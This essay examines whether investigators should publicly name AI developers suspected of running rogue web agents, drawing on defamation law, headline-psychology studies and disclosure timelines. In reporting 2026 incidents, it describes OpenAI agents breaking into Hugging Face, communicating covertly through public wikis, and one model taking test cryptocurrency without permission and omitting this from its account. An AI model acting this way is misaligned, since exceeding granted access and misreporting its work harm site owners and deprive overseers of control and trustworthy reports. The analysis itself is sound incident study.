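Even a hedge that reaches readers may not protect the company. Wegner, Wenzlaff and colleagues (1981), in *Incrimination Through Innuendo*, showed students headlines about people they had never heard of and asked for their impressions of each person. Some headlines made an accusation, such as "Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia". Others turned an accusation into a question, denied it, or reported something harmless. Direct accusations produced the worst impressions, but questions were nearly as damaging, and even denials left a worse impression than the harmless headlines. In another experiment, the questions did damage even when they were attributed to a disreputable newspaper.

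The students had only the headline to go on, and they were judging strangers. The result therefore applies best to a small developer that most readers first hear of in a story about hacking. People already have opinions about OpenAI, so one headline should change those opinions less.

A qualification in the eighth paragraph of an article is likely to correct a misleading headline only partly, even for people who read it. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) gave everyone the same articles under different headlines. One article reported that burglaries had risen 0.2% in the past year but fallen 10% over the decade, and the headline emphasised either the small rise or the large fall. Misleading headlines affected what people remembered and concluded from the articles, even though the full facts were in the text. In a second experiment,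 a headline about one person in a story influenced readers' impressions of another person whose face appeared beside it.

Readers can also misinterpret words for probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, "likely" as above 66% and "unlikely" as below 33%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to read sentences from the panel's reports and state the probability they thought each sentence conveyed. The answers were often closer to 50% than the definitions allow. Budescu and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought readers' answers closer to the intended meaning.

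An investigator who thinks there is a 15% chance that OpenAI is responsible might call this "unlikely", and readers might take that to mean 35% or 40%. If the investigator had excellent evidence and wrote "very likely", the same readers would underestimate the probability. Phrases such as "consistent with" and "may be linked to" are worse, because they have no agreed range and readers have to supply one. Budescu and colleagues (2012) surveyed Americans and found that their interpretations of the climate panel's words varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change. Someone who already thinks OpenAI is reckless may similarly read "may be linked to" as "is linked to".

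A later correction may not repair the damage. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), Emily Thorson showed people an untrue, negative claim about a political candidate and corrected it immediately. People who accepted the correction still thought less of the candidate than people who had never seen the claim.

None of these experiments used AI companies or the wording of the 2026 reports. A researcher could test this directly and cheaply by giving three groups of readers different versions of the Canadian story, one with no company named, one with Transluce's disclaimer, and one with a flat accusation, then asking how likely it is that OpenAI ran the agents. If readers who saw the disclaimer answered much like those who saw the accusation, the disclaimer would be doing very little to reduce suspicion of OpenAI.

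### Who is harmed

The named developer risks losing customers, staff, investors and political goodwill. None of the coverage cited here reports a cancelled contract or any other measured commercial loss from a doubtful attribution. Such a loss would be hard to isolate because the doubtful cases appeared alongside confirmed ones. If a hospital had dropped OpenAI on 24 September, the New Mexico attempt might have been the reason, but the confirmed intrusion into an Australian Medicare portal would be a much more likely one.

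The political risk is easier to see. After the Australian intrusion, Albanese set up a taskforce to consider "possible law enforcement and legislative responses", according to Help Net Security. elDiarioAR quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, arguing that AI labs should be closed if they can't contain their experiments. Confirmed incidents justify a debate about such measures. A false attribution increases the pressure for them without providing any evidence that they are needed, particularly if it suggests that a company's latest controls have failed.

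A wrong name also wastes the time of the people who search the developer's records, which may delay warnings to other victims. According to elDiarioAR, OpenAI took nearly three months to tell Australia about the intrusion. The company's spokeswoman said reviewers had been investigating other events and that it was giving priority to the most serious incidents. If reviewers put a well-publicised false lead ahead of other cases, an organisation that OpenAI's agents did attack will hear about it later.

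Naming the wrong developer also gives the real source little reason to look for a problem. If another developer's agents sent the Canadian requests, its engineers could read that the tactics resembled OpenAI's and reasonably assume that the matter didn't involve them. The behaviour might then remain in the model's next version, and the logs that could have identified the source might be deleted on schedule. The hedge helps somewhat, because other companies can see from "We do not confidently attribute" that the question is open, but a headline about OpenAI's agents makes it look settled.

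News coverage can hurt the affected site even when the attempt failed, because people may conclude that an agency lost their records. Global News referred to "the hacks of several U.S. federal and state government websites", although Transluce had described much of that activity as aggressive tactics short of hacking. TechRadar wrote that the bots were after "private information", when in Canada they were seeking century-old divorce data. Mint described the July attack as an "incident involving AI agents from Hugging Face", which made Hugging Face look like the culprit when it was a victim. A wrong name can also send a site's administrator to a company with no records of the visit, as a report naming only Claude would probably have done in the Amap case.

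Investigators who name a possible developer risk their credibility, partly because others may attribute claims to them that they never made. Nolan and elDiarioAR both reported that Transluce had found that OpenAI's agents attacked the University of New Mexico. If OpenAI showed that the traffic wasn't its own, many readers would remember that Transluce got it wrong, and OpenAI could cite the mistake when disputing a stronger attribution.

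Stating the doubt openly harms an investigator much less. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Admitting uncertainty reduced trust in the figures and their source only slightly, and mainly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range. The experiments concerned statistics such as unemployment, not accusations, but they give investigators little reason to sound surer than they are. The hedge may well protect the investigator better than the company, because an investigator accused of a mistake can point to the disclaimer, but the company still has to deal with people who never saw it.

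### Does one more doubtful case matter?

Some people will feel that being named can do OpenAI little further harm, because it had already confirmed the Hugging Face attack, the wiki posts and the Australian intrusion. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* describes another case, which OpenAI itself disclosed. On 26 June a model in training took test cryptocurrency, which has no monetary value, from a wallet it had no permission to use, and then left this out of its account of the work. Compared with these incidents, 13 failed requests to a Canadian archive look trivial.

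But the same record also makes a false link believable. A reader who knows about the test cryptocurrency will find it easy to accept that OpenAI's agents attacked a cryptocurrency exchange in September, although these are separate events. The June case is some evidence of what OpenAI's models are inclined to do, though other developers' models might do the same in that position. It is not evidence that OpenAI's models were on the exchange's website three months later.

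Both arguments can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose readers believe 80% of doubtful stories about a notorious company and 30% of those about an unknown one, and that a believed story does 1 unit of damage to the notorious company and 10 to the unknown one. The average damage per story is then 0.8 units for the notorious company and 3 for the unknown one, so the objection is right about any single story. But if investigators name the notorious company in ten doubtful cases for every one in which they name the unknown company, the notorious company suffers 8 units of damage in total and the unknown one suffers 3.

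The harm also depends on what the story alleges. The Canadian requests came in the same weeks as the confirmed wiki activity and involved similar conduct, so wrongly attributing them to OpenAI would barely change what people believe about the company. Attributing the September activity to OpenAI would support a new charge, that its agents were still loose after it had tightened its controls. Attributing the November 2025 activity to OpenAI would move the start of the problem back by months and raise the question of what the company knew. Doubtful reports like these can do a lot of harm even to a company with a bad record.

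## What does defamation law say about naming a suspected company?

If an investigator blames the wrong company for an agent's behaviour, the company may be able to sue for defamation, which broadly means publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Such a suit is hard to win in the United States, especially for a famous company. In England, the publisher has to prove more, but the company has to show a serious financial loss.

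### False statements of fact in American law

The U.S. Supreme Court set out most of the American rules in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990). Milkovich, an Ohio high school wrestling coach, testified at a hearing and again in court about a brawl involving his team at a 1974 match. A sports columnist then wrote that anyone who had been at the match "knows in his heart" that Milkovich had lied under oath. Milkovich sued for libel, but Ohio's courts eventually threw out the suit because they considered the column opinion.

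The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that readers could reasonably take the column as an accusation of perjury, and that a court could test the accusation by comparing what Milkovich had said on the two occasions. Adding "in my opinion" to "Jones is a liar" doesn't protect the speaker, because the sentence can damage Jones's reputation just as much. But the Constitution protects opinions that nobody could prove false. The Court's example was a remark that a mayor shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin.

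"Company A's agents sent these requests" is a statement that evidence can prove false, because A's records should show whether they did. Adding "we think" does not make it a protected opinion. "Company A is careless with other people's websites" is much closer to a protected opinion, like the remark about the mayor.

When the subject is of public concern and the defendant is part of the media, the company has to prove that the statement is false. The Court adopted this rule in 1986. In *Milkovich* it again left open whether the rule covers defendants outside the media, which could matter to a research lab or a group of volunteers.

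The company must also prove that the publisher was at fault, and the degree of fault required depends on how well known the company is. Under *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964) and later rulings, public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice" with clear and convincing evidence. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the publisher acted out of spite. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), a private person needs to prove only some lesser fault, usually negligence, but can't collect punitive damages without proving actual malice. The Court reasoned that public figures can more easily use the media to answer a false claim and have accepted more public scrutiny.

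OpenAI would very probably count as a public figure in a dispute about its agents. A small developer that most people first hear of through the accusation might not, so an investigator who wrongly names one faces a greater legal risk.

A hedge can even help the company prove actual malice. The Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that a publisher is reckless if it had serious doubts about the truth of what it published. An investigator who states a link as fact in the title and calls it unconfirmed in the sixth paragraph has put those doubts in writing. The collusion.wiki report also stated the link more firmly in its title than in its text, but OpenAI confirmed the link a day later, and nobody can win a defamation suit over a true statement.

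### Publishing the data beside the inference

Under section 566 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American common law that judges often follow, a person can sue over an opinion only if it implies defamatory facts that the speaker has not disclosed. *Demystifying the Law on Opinion*, by media lawyers Counts and Argentieri, similarly describes the central question as whether a reasonable reader would think the speaker was asserting a defamatory fact or knew of one they had not disclosed.

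If an investigator writes, "Our analysis leads us to believe that company A was responsible," readers will assume that the analysis found something damning. If the investigator instead writes, "The requests used the same three tactics as A's earlier agents, and we think A was probably responsible," readers can see how little evidence the conclusion rests on and reject it. An investigator therefore has a legal reason, as well as a scientific one, to publish the records next to the inference.

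Disclosing the facts behind an opinion doesn't fully protect the speaker. In *Milkovich*, the Court warned that an opinion can still imply a false fact if the disclosed facts are wrong or incomplete, or if the speaker has assessed them badly. In the Amap case, a report could have shown every "claude" label accurately and concluded that the agents were probably Claude, but left out the Tencent Cloud addresses. The disclosed facts would have been true but incomplete, so a report also needs to include the evidence against its attribution.

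Patent attorney Scott Horstemeyer sued EFF, a digital rights nonprofit, over a post in its "Stupid Patent of the Month" series. EFF replied that the post contained no false facts and that its opinions were based on disclosed, undisputed facts. Horstemeyer dropped the suit before any court ruled on this argument, and he remained free to refile the suit.

### England and Wales

Under section 1 of the UK Parliament's *Defamation Act 2013*, which applies only in England and Wales, a business can't sue unless the statement has caused it serious financial loss or is likely to. This would be an obstacle for most developers named in 2026, because the press reported no measured commercial loss from the doubtful attributions. A start-up that lost its main investor after a false report would have a much better case.

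Once a company has met that requirement, the publisher needs a defence. The most obvious is that the statement is substantially true, but the publisher has to prove it, whereas in the United States the company usually has to prove it false. If a report makes several accusations and the publisher can prove only some of them, the defence still succeeds under the Act as long as the others do no serious additional harm to the company's reputation. For example, a writer who blamed OpenAI for both the Australian and the New Mexico attempts might be able to prove only the Australian accusation, and would then argue that the New Mexico one did little further harm.

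Honest opinion is another defence. The statement must be an opinion and indicate its basis, at least in general terms, and an honest person could have held that opinion on facts that existed at the time. The defence fails if the company shows that the publisher didn't hold the opinion. A flat statement that A's agent attacked an archive would probably count as fact. The same claim is more likely to count as opinion if the investigator presents it as a deduction from records that the report describes.

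The public interest defence may suit an investigator better because it covers facts as well as opinions and can succeed even if the attribution was wrong. The publisher must show that the statement concerned a matter of public interest and that they reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. The court considers all the circumstances, which would include how carefully the investigator checked the evidence and whether the company had a chance to comment.

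The Act gives extra protection to statements in a scientific journal if the editor and an independent expert reviewed them first. The quick web reports of September and October would not meet this condition. A fair and accurate summary of a government's public notice also has protection, so a writer is safer summarising an official announcement about an agent than repeating a volunteer's post. An English court can hear a case against someone based outside the UK only if England and Wales is clearly the most appropriate place for it, which a Californian developer would struggle to show against a Californian lab.

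### Guilt, suspicion and investigation

English courts distinguish between saying that someone did something, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect they did it, and that there are grounds to investigate whether they did. Lawyers call these the Chase levels, after *Chase v Newsgroup Newspapers Ltd* (2002), in which the England and Wales Court of Appeal described them.

In June 2000 *The Sun* reported under the headline "Nurse is probed over 18 deaths" that Elaine Chase, a children's nurse, was suspected of giving terminally ill patients overdoses. Police were investigating, but the following February they concluded that she had played no part in hastening any child's death. The newspaper argued in its defence that the articles meant only that there had been reasonable grounds to suspect her. The court refused to allow this defence, which relied mostly on other people's allegations.

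The paper could not rely on the mildest meaning, that there were grounds to investigate, because its articles had repeatedly compared the nurse with Beverley Allitt and Harold Shipman, who had murdered their patients. Similarly, a cautious sentence about an agent can become a stronger accusation if the rest of the article describes the named company's confirmed break-ins.

The table gives three versions of one sentence and what a publisher relying on truth would have to prove for each.

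| Sentence | Meaning | What the publisher must prove |
|---|---|---|
| "Company A's agent sent hostile requests to the archive." | Guilt | That A's agent sent them |
| "There are reasonable grounds to suspect that company A's agent sent hostile requests to the archive." | Reasonable grounds to suspect | That such grounds existed when the report came out, normally because of something A did |
| "Somebody should check company A's records to see whether its agent sent hostile requests to the archive." | Grounds to investigate | That the facts justified an inquiry |

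A publisher that accuses a company of guilt has to show that the accusation is more likely than not to be true, and an improbable allegation needs stronger evidence. If readers take "company A's agent" to mean that A sent the agent, it isn't enough to prove that a customer sent it using A's model.

Reasonable suspicion must normally be based on the company's own conduct, although the Court of Appeal accepted that strong circumstantial evidence might sometimes be enough. The labels in the Amap traffic would be poor grounds for suspecting Anthropic, because somebody else's agent can call itself Claude without Anthropic doing anything. There would be better grounds for suspecting a company if the traffic stopped just after its employees discovered it. The publisher can't use events after publication to justify the suspicion. By the same logic, if the grounds were reasonable at publication, the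 publisher doesn't lose the defence when the company later clears itself.

Law Gazette's *The three degrees, suspicious minds and hearsay* notes that an official inquiry may be enough to support the mildest version of the allegation. Shared tactics and dates might also justify asking a company to check its records, even if they fall well short of showing that it was responsible.

Journalists can be liable for repeating someone else's attribution. Under what English lawyers call the repetition rule, a newspaper that reports a rumour has to prove that the rumour was true, not just that it existed. A newspaper that wrote "Researchers say company A's agents attacked the archive" would therefore have to prove that A's agents did it, or rely on another defence such as public interest.

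Transluce's sentence about the Canadian requests seems closest to alleging grounds to investigate, though a court might read it as alleging reasonable suspicion because other parts of the same investigation did attribute activity to OpenAI. The court would not have to choose one of the three levels. The High Court (2022) described them as points on a continuum, and the judge in *Brown v Bower and Another* (2017) called them a helpful shorthand, "not a straitjacket". The court decides on the single meaning a reasonable reader would take from the words, and the judge in *Charman v Orion Publishing Group Ltd and others* (2005) observed that such a reader may well not think in phrases like "reasonable grounds to suspect".

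### Is "malicious" a fact?

Security companies have gone to court over some of the words that investigators use for agents. In October 2016 Malwarebytes, which makes anti-malware software, began flagging its competitor Enigma's products as "malicious", as "threats" and as "potentially unwanted programs". Enigma sued for false advertising. Like a defamation claim, a false advertising claim depends on whether the words state facts.

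A district judge dismissed the case in 2021 because he considered the labels opinions. According to Malwarebytes' announcement, he noted that users knew the company's criteria and could overrule its software. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed most of that decision in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023). The majority held that "malicious" and "threat" were factual because a security company uses them to identify harmful software, and experts can check whether a program is harmful. It considered "potentially unwanted" too vague to be a factual claim. The dissenting judge thought all the labels were opinions and warned that security companies would become afraid to classify software.

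Back in the lower court, Malwarebytes argued that it had disclosed its definitions, so a reasonable customer would not think the labels meant malware (Tushnet, 2024, *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?*). Enigma replied with hundreds of complaints from users who had thought the labels meant malware. In June 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the suit. It did not decide whether the labels were false, but it allowed Enigma to keep trying to prove that they were.

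An investigator who calls a request "malicious" is therefore probably making a factual claim and needs evidence that the request could have done harm. The users' complaints suggest that explaining a term does little good if readers see only the label. A careful definition on a methods page may not protect an investigator who publishes a headline about "malicious OpenAI agents".

### Ubiquiti and Brian Krebs

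In March 2021 Brian Krebs, an independent computer security journalist, published stories about a breach at Ubiquiti, a maker of networking equipment. The company's share price fell by about 20%, reducing its market value by more than $4 billion. Ubiquiti later sued him for defamation. Law360's *Ubiquiti Hits Journalist Brian Krebs With Defamation Claims* reports that the company alleged he had falsely accused it of covering up a cyberattack.

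Krebs's only source was a Ubiquiti employee, Nickolas Sharp, whom federal prosecutors charged that December. Slashdot's *Ubiquiti Files Case Against Security Blogger Krebs Over 'False Accusations'* quotes the company's claim that it had promptly told customers about the attack and that Krebs had ignored this to attract readers. *Note this is how you handle bad reporting* quotes an August 2022 statement in which Krebs acknowledged that his sole source was under indictment for offences including giving false information to the press. The original stories also appear to be gone from his site. His statement didn't establish whether he was legally at fault when he published them.

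Sharp worked inside the company, so he seemed able to confirm what outsiders could only guess. If an unnamed employee tells an investigator that a developer's agents were responsible, the investigator should ask what the employee gains from saying so and look for a log or an independent second source.

### Legal costs and anti-SLAPP laws

A defendant can be in the right and still not be able to afford the case. Enigma's suit against Malwarebytes was still at the motion-to-dismiss stage almost eight years after the labels appeared. In *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, law professor Goldman wonders how much money the two companies have to spend on the case and predicts that most security vendors will never again call a competitor's product malicious, even when it is. Malwarebytes had a business that could pay its lawyers. Enigma also sued Bleeping Computer, a technology website, over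 a negative review in 2016. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malwarebytes Wins Legal Tussle Against Alleged PUP-Maker*, Bleeping Computer countersued and the two eventually settled out of court.

A volunteer who finds agent traffic has no legal budget, and the cheapest way to avoid a defamation suit is to leave out the company's name, even when good evidence links the company to the traffic.

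"SLAPP" (strategic lawsuit against public participation) is critics' term for a suit that mainly aims to silence someone. Many American states have anti-SLAPP laws that let a defendant seek early dismissal. In California, the defendant must first show that the suit is about speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show a probability of winning, usually before it can demand documents from the defendant. If the plaintiff fails, it generally pays the defendant's legal fees. A report about agents probing government websites should easily count as speech on a public issue, so a developer that sued Transluce in California would need early evidence that the attribution was false.

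These laws vary by state, and there is no general federal one. They also don't prevent a threatening letter from pressuring a volunteer into deleting a post before anyone sues. England's equivalent covers only claims connected with reporting on economic crime, and an agent's requests to a public archive probably would not be economic crime.

A defendant needs a lawyer at the start, even if the case ends quickly. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2026) reports that the publishing platform Substack, through its legal programme, defended the independent journalist Jeff Stein against a defamation suit that his lawyers described as a SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation). A judge dismissed the suit on 9 July. Investigators who publish on their own websites would need to find similar help.

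In replies the press quoted, OpenAI and Tencent disputed parts of the 2026 reports or played them down, but did not threaten to sue. That is weak evidence of how developers behave in private, because a lawyer's letter can stay confidential. But a developer has a good reason not to sue in the United States over an attribution that might be right. If the case got past the early motions, the investigator could demand the developer's logs.

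## What is gained by publishing activity nobody has explained?

An investigator who fears a lawsuit can publish an agent's activity without naming a company, or publish nothing. Even without a company's name, the report could help affected sites learn what happened to them, help a developer recognise its own agents, let other investigators extend the work, and allow governments to act. The events of 2026 provide much stronger evidence for some of these benefits than for others.

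### What Hugging Face disclosed

The July attack on Hugging Face is the best test, because the company went public before it knew whose agents had broken in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended, describes a break-in that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish. The company named no suspect, and said that it did not know which model the agents had used and that it had reported the incident to law enforcement. It came closest to attribution when it said that the harness seemed to be based on software for security research.

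When OpenAI learned of the break-in, it did not recognise its own agents. According to its August technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged unusual activity in its research systems. Staff traced the activity to a security test but saw no connection with Hugging Face.

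The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they again contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

Hugging Face's disclosure did not directly prompt OpenAI's finding. OpenAI's own alert started the inquiry, and the two companies made the connection privately by comparing credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked for the credentials to be cancelled and found out that they already had been, because of its own agents' attack. OpenAI would presumably have made the same request if Hugging Face had published nothing. The disclosure may have helped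 a little, since OpenAI's staff already knew about a break-in when they found the credentials.

A more detailed disclosure might have alerted OpenAI sooner. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) notes that Hugging Face did not publish its indicators of compromise, which are the addresses, file names and other traces that others could use to recognise the same intruder. If Hugging Face already had the name of OpenAI's server on 16 July and had published it, OpenAI might have made the connection three or four days earlier. Those days mattered because agents were still breaking further into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. But a private message with the server's name would have worked just as well, and the two companies were already in contact on 17 July.

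Some benefits of the disclosure didn't depend on knowing the culprit. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. It also warned other companies that commercial AI models had refused to help analyse the attack because the logs were full of real attack commands. It recommended that they have a model ready that they could run themselves.

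Without an explanation, though, people had to guess. Hugging Face suggested that the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an openly available model without any. Both guesses were wrong, because OpenAI was running the models itself, with their usual refusals reduced for a test. ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026) quotes the investor and presidential adviser David Sacks arguing that safety restrictions put American models at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. His point about defenders still holds now that the attacker is known. But a reader who concluded that the main danger was criminals with altered models would have overlooked the danger from a developer's own tests.

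### What people learned once they knew it was OpenAI

After OpenAI (2026) published its statement of 21 July, people knew whom to question. Fortune (2026) reported three days later that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about the incident. OpenAI promised that a technical report would follow its review.

The August reports answered some of those demands. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It also found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, which corrected OpenAI's July statement that the models were looking for the test's solutions.

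OpenAI's report is most useful on the company's earlier mistakes. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents that were communicating without authorisation during the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. People outside the company had to know that the tests were OpenAI's before they could ask about those decisions.

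Even after OpenAI had accepted responsibility, some of the names in the evidence were misleading. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach), Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on 27 July and three days later corrected what it had written about third parties. The agents had worked partly through a website labelled CyberGym, the name of a security benchmark, but an unknown third party had set up and labelled the site. According to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the maintainers of ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was using, had no part in running the test. A reader who saw only the two benchmarks' names might have blamed researchers who had nothing to do with the attack.

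### What OpenAI did not disclose

Hugging Face's security team noticed the break-in, but the owner of a small website may depend on the developer or an outside investigator to explain what happened.

Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look more closely at activity like that on the German wiki, but others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI disputes the part about its legal team, and outsiders can't tell who is right because the four sources are anonymous. Either way, OpenAI had not told the public about the wiki, although its officials had reportedly known for weeks.

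OpenAI had an obvious opportunity to disclose the wiki activity on 28 July, when it added to its statement that it had not identified any other activity as severe or as large in scale as the Hugging Face attack. That could be true, since the agents posted messages on the wiki but did not take over the company behind the site. But a reader would not have learned from the statement that OpenAI's agents had written thousands of posts on someone else's website.

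*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives a timeline in which a moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and began deleting them. The moderator therefore didn't need investigators to discover that something was wrong, but the wiki had no explanation for three months.

The Australian government waited about as long. OpenAI told it about the Medicare statistics portal 12 weeks after agents had accessed the site. In a New York Times story carried by DT Next, OpenAI said that it had many cases to verify and that this would take months. That is a reasonable excuse for cases OpenAI had not yet examined, because a hasty notice could be wrong, but a poor one for the wiki, which OpenAI-related addresses had visited in June.

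| Where the agents were active | When | First public account | Public acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | OpenAI, 5 days later |
| German wiki | Mostly 24 May–22 June | 4 September, by outside researchers and Reuters | OpenAI, 1 day later |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 23 September, by Australia's prime minister | OpenAI, the same day |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | 30 September, by Transluce | None by early December |
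| Amap | 28 September–8 October | 4 October, by volunteers | Tencent, 12 days later |

Publicity doesn't account for all the short gaps in the last column. OpenAI's own alert led to the Hugging Face acknowledgement, and the company had privately told the Australian government about the Medicare portal before anyone announced it. The wiki is much better evidence that publicity works, since OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks and then confirmed the incident within a day of publication. But the evidence against the company was also unusually strong in that case. Publicity has produced no comparable answer about the Canadian requests, where the evidence against OpenAI is weak.

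### Developers' own reports and legal duties

Outsiders would have less to guess about if developers promptly reported incidents themselves. OpenAI has a web page for misalignment reports. Eicher and colleagues link to it, and to disclosures by Anthropic and Google, when they list known cases involving American labs. OpenAI also disclosed the case in which a model took test cryptocurrency. But developers choose which incidents to publish and when. If an incident isn't on OpenAI's page, a reader can't tell whether the company missed it or decided to leave it out.

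Some laws limit that choice. The EU's AI Act already requires the developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

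These laws would probably not have helped with the Canadian requests. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to people's health, property or the environment, and disruption of critical infrastructure. California's covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Thirteen failed requests to an archive would almost certainly meet neither definition.

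Even a reportable incident may stay secret, because developers report to officials and California exempts those reports from its public records law. So an archive's administrator could wait a long time to hear about one. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) notes that some experts want rules forcing companies to make incidents like the wiki public.

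An organisation that an agent breaks into may have duties too. Under EU data protection law, it normally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell a regulator. An organisation can't report a breach or warn the people affected until it knows about the breach, so an investigator has good reason to contact it even when nobody knows who sent the agent.

### How investigators and governments used the reports

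Other investigators quickly used what was published. Within hours of the wiki report, Willison had turned the researchers' data into a searchable database, and there were already signs that agents had used other wikis. Five days later, Nolan described discoveries on at least 12 more websites.

The start-up Parse, which converts websites into data for software developers, had no part in the attack. Its engineers wrongly suspected that OpenAI's agents had used its service, and while looking for them found nearly a million shortened links that the agents had created between 9 and 13 July. DT Next quotes OpenAI as saying that it had not reviewed Parse's report but that the activity was consistent with what it was already investigating.

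Hugging Face gave a similar reason for releasing its full timeline. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes it as doing so "because the technique matters more than the incident". A website owner who knows what kinds of requests to look for can search old logs without knowing which company sent them. However, all these follow-up searches started from activity that OpenAI had confirmed or would confirm within a day, so they don't show how much investigators would find if they started from activity nobody had explained.

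Governments are harder to prompt into action than volunteers. After the wiki report, Euronews (2026) described a call for the EU's AI Office to take urgent action instead of letting companies regulate themselves. Willison noted that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, had already called for a congressional investigation of OpenAI. Such calls are not yet government action. Australia did set up a taskforce, but the government had heard about the Medicare portal from OpenAI itself.

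The Canadian case is the closest there is to a test of what publishing unexplained activity achieves. The cyber centre issued its statement after Transluce's private warning but before publication, so the warning was apparently enough to produce the government's first response. Publication then let other archives and libraries know what to look for.

### What the name adds to the data

When a report already contains the requests, their dates and a description of the agent's behaviour, readers learn from the addition of "possibly OpenAI" which company could check its internal logs, though the name adds no evidence about the requests. Journalists can then ask that company about the activity, and administrators who find similar traffic know whom to contact.

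An investigator can ask the same people the same question in a private message, without the harm of a public accusation, but the message has to contain the right details. Contact between OpenAI and Hugging Face on 17 July did not answer the question, but a comparison of credentials on 20 July did. An investigator can also send the details of some unexplained requests to five developers at once and ask each to search its logs, whereas naming one company in a report puts the question only to that company.

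A company can ignore a private message, or find the answer and keep it quiet. Naming the company publicly makes silence more embarrassing, but only if readers think it has something to answer for. If the evidence is weak, a general reply is usually enough, as it was in the Canadian case.

A reasonable argument for naming the developer is that an investigator who notices a resemblance to its agents and leaves it out is withholding relevant information. Experts may notice the resemblance anyway and announce it with less care. Sometimes an investigator can't leave the name out without damaging the data. For example, anyone who publishes the US Department of Education requests with their "oai" tags intact has pointed to OpenAI, even if the accompanying text doesn't name the company. Removing the tags would protect OpenAI from suspicion, but would also remove the best clue and make it harder for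 other investigators to find a mistake.

Naming a possible developer adds much less for activity like the Canadian requests, which contained no such label. Without naming OpenAI publicly, investigators can still publish the requests in full, let others compare them with whatever they have, and email OpenAI the same questions.

### The costs of publishing

Agents that can search the web may find a report about themselves. Agents in the Tencent fleet did, and some wrote to an inbox that the researchers had advertised in hidden text. The researchers and their own Claude agent used the inbox to run a service that offered to fetch data from the web. In one exchange that Eicher and colleagues reproduce, an agent thanked them, said their answer agreed with its own, and declared its task complete. The researchers learned something about the agent's surroundings, but they also helped it with the task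 they were investigating.

Waiting to publish until the activity stops would avoid this problem and keep the operator from changing its setup in response, but it would leave affected sites without a warning while the agents were still trying to get in. An investigator can usually warn those sites privately and publish later, if someone knows which sites they are.

Reports could also influence future models. Willison wondered whether new OpenAI agents already knew which wiki to use because of their training. Nobody has confirmed this. If training can have that effect, a detailed report in a later model's training data might teach it similar habits, although that is even more speculative.

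A more immediate risk is exposing private information. Nolan describes how the software developer Kenneth DeGraff linked agent activity to a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University. The agents had requested one news page tens of thousands of times, and their requests left somebody's access key in a log that anyone could read. An investigator who links to such a log as evidence also leads readers to the key. In the Hugging Face attack, agents tried to download employees' private messages, so their traces could contain much more sensitive material. Removing a key after publication may not help, because people copy a published dataset within hours, as Willison did with the wiki posts. The investigator has to look for keys and personal details before publishing, and tell the owner of any exposed key to replace it.

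Published methods can help attackers as well as website owners. Willison's post about the wiki reprints one agent's instructions for getting around a restriction, in enough detail for a reader to try them. Most readers could have understood the incident without that passage. OpenAI's technical report is even more detailed, but the company had told the maker of the affected software about the flaws and worked with it to test the repairs. An investigator who doesn't know whose agent was involved can do the same, because the maker can repair a flaw without knowing who exploited it.

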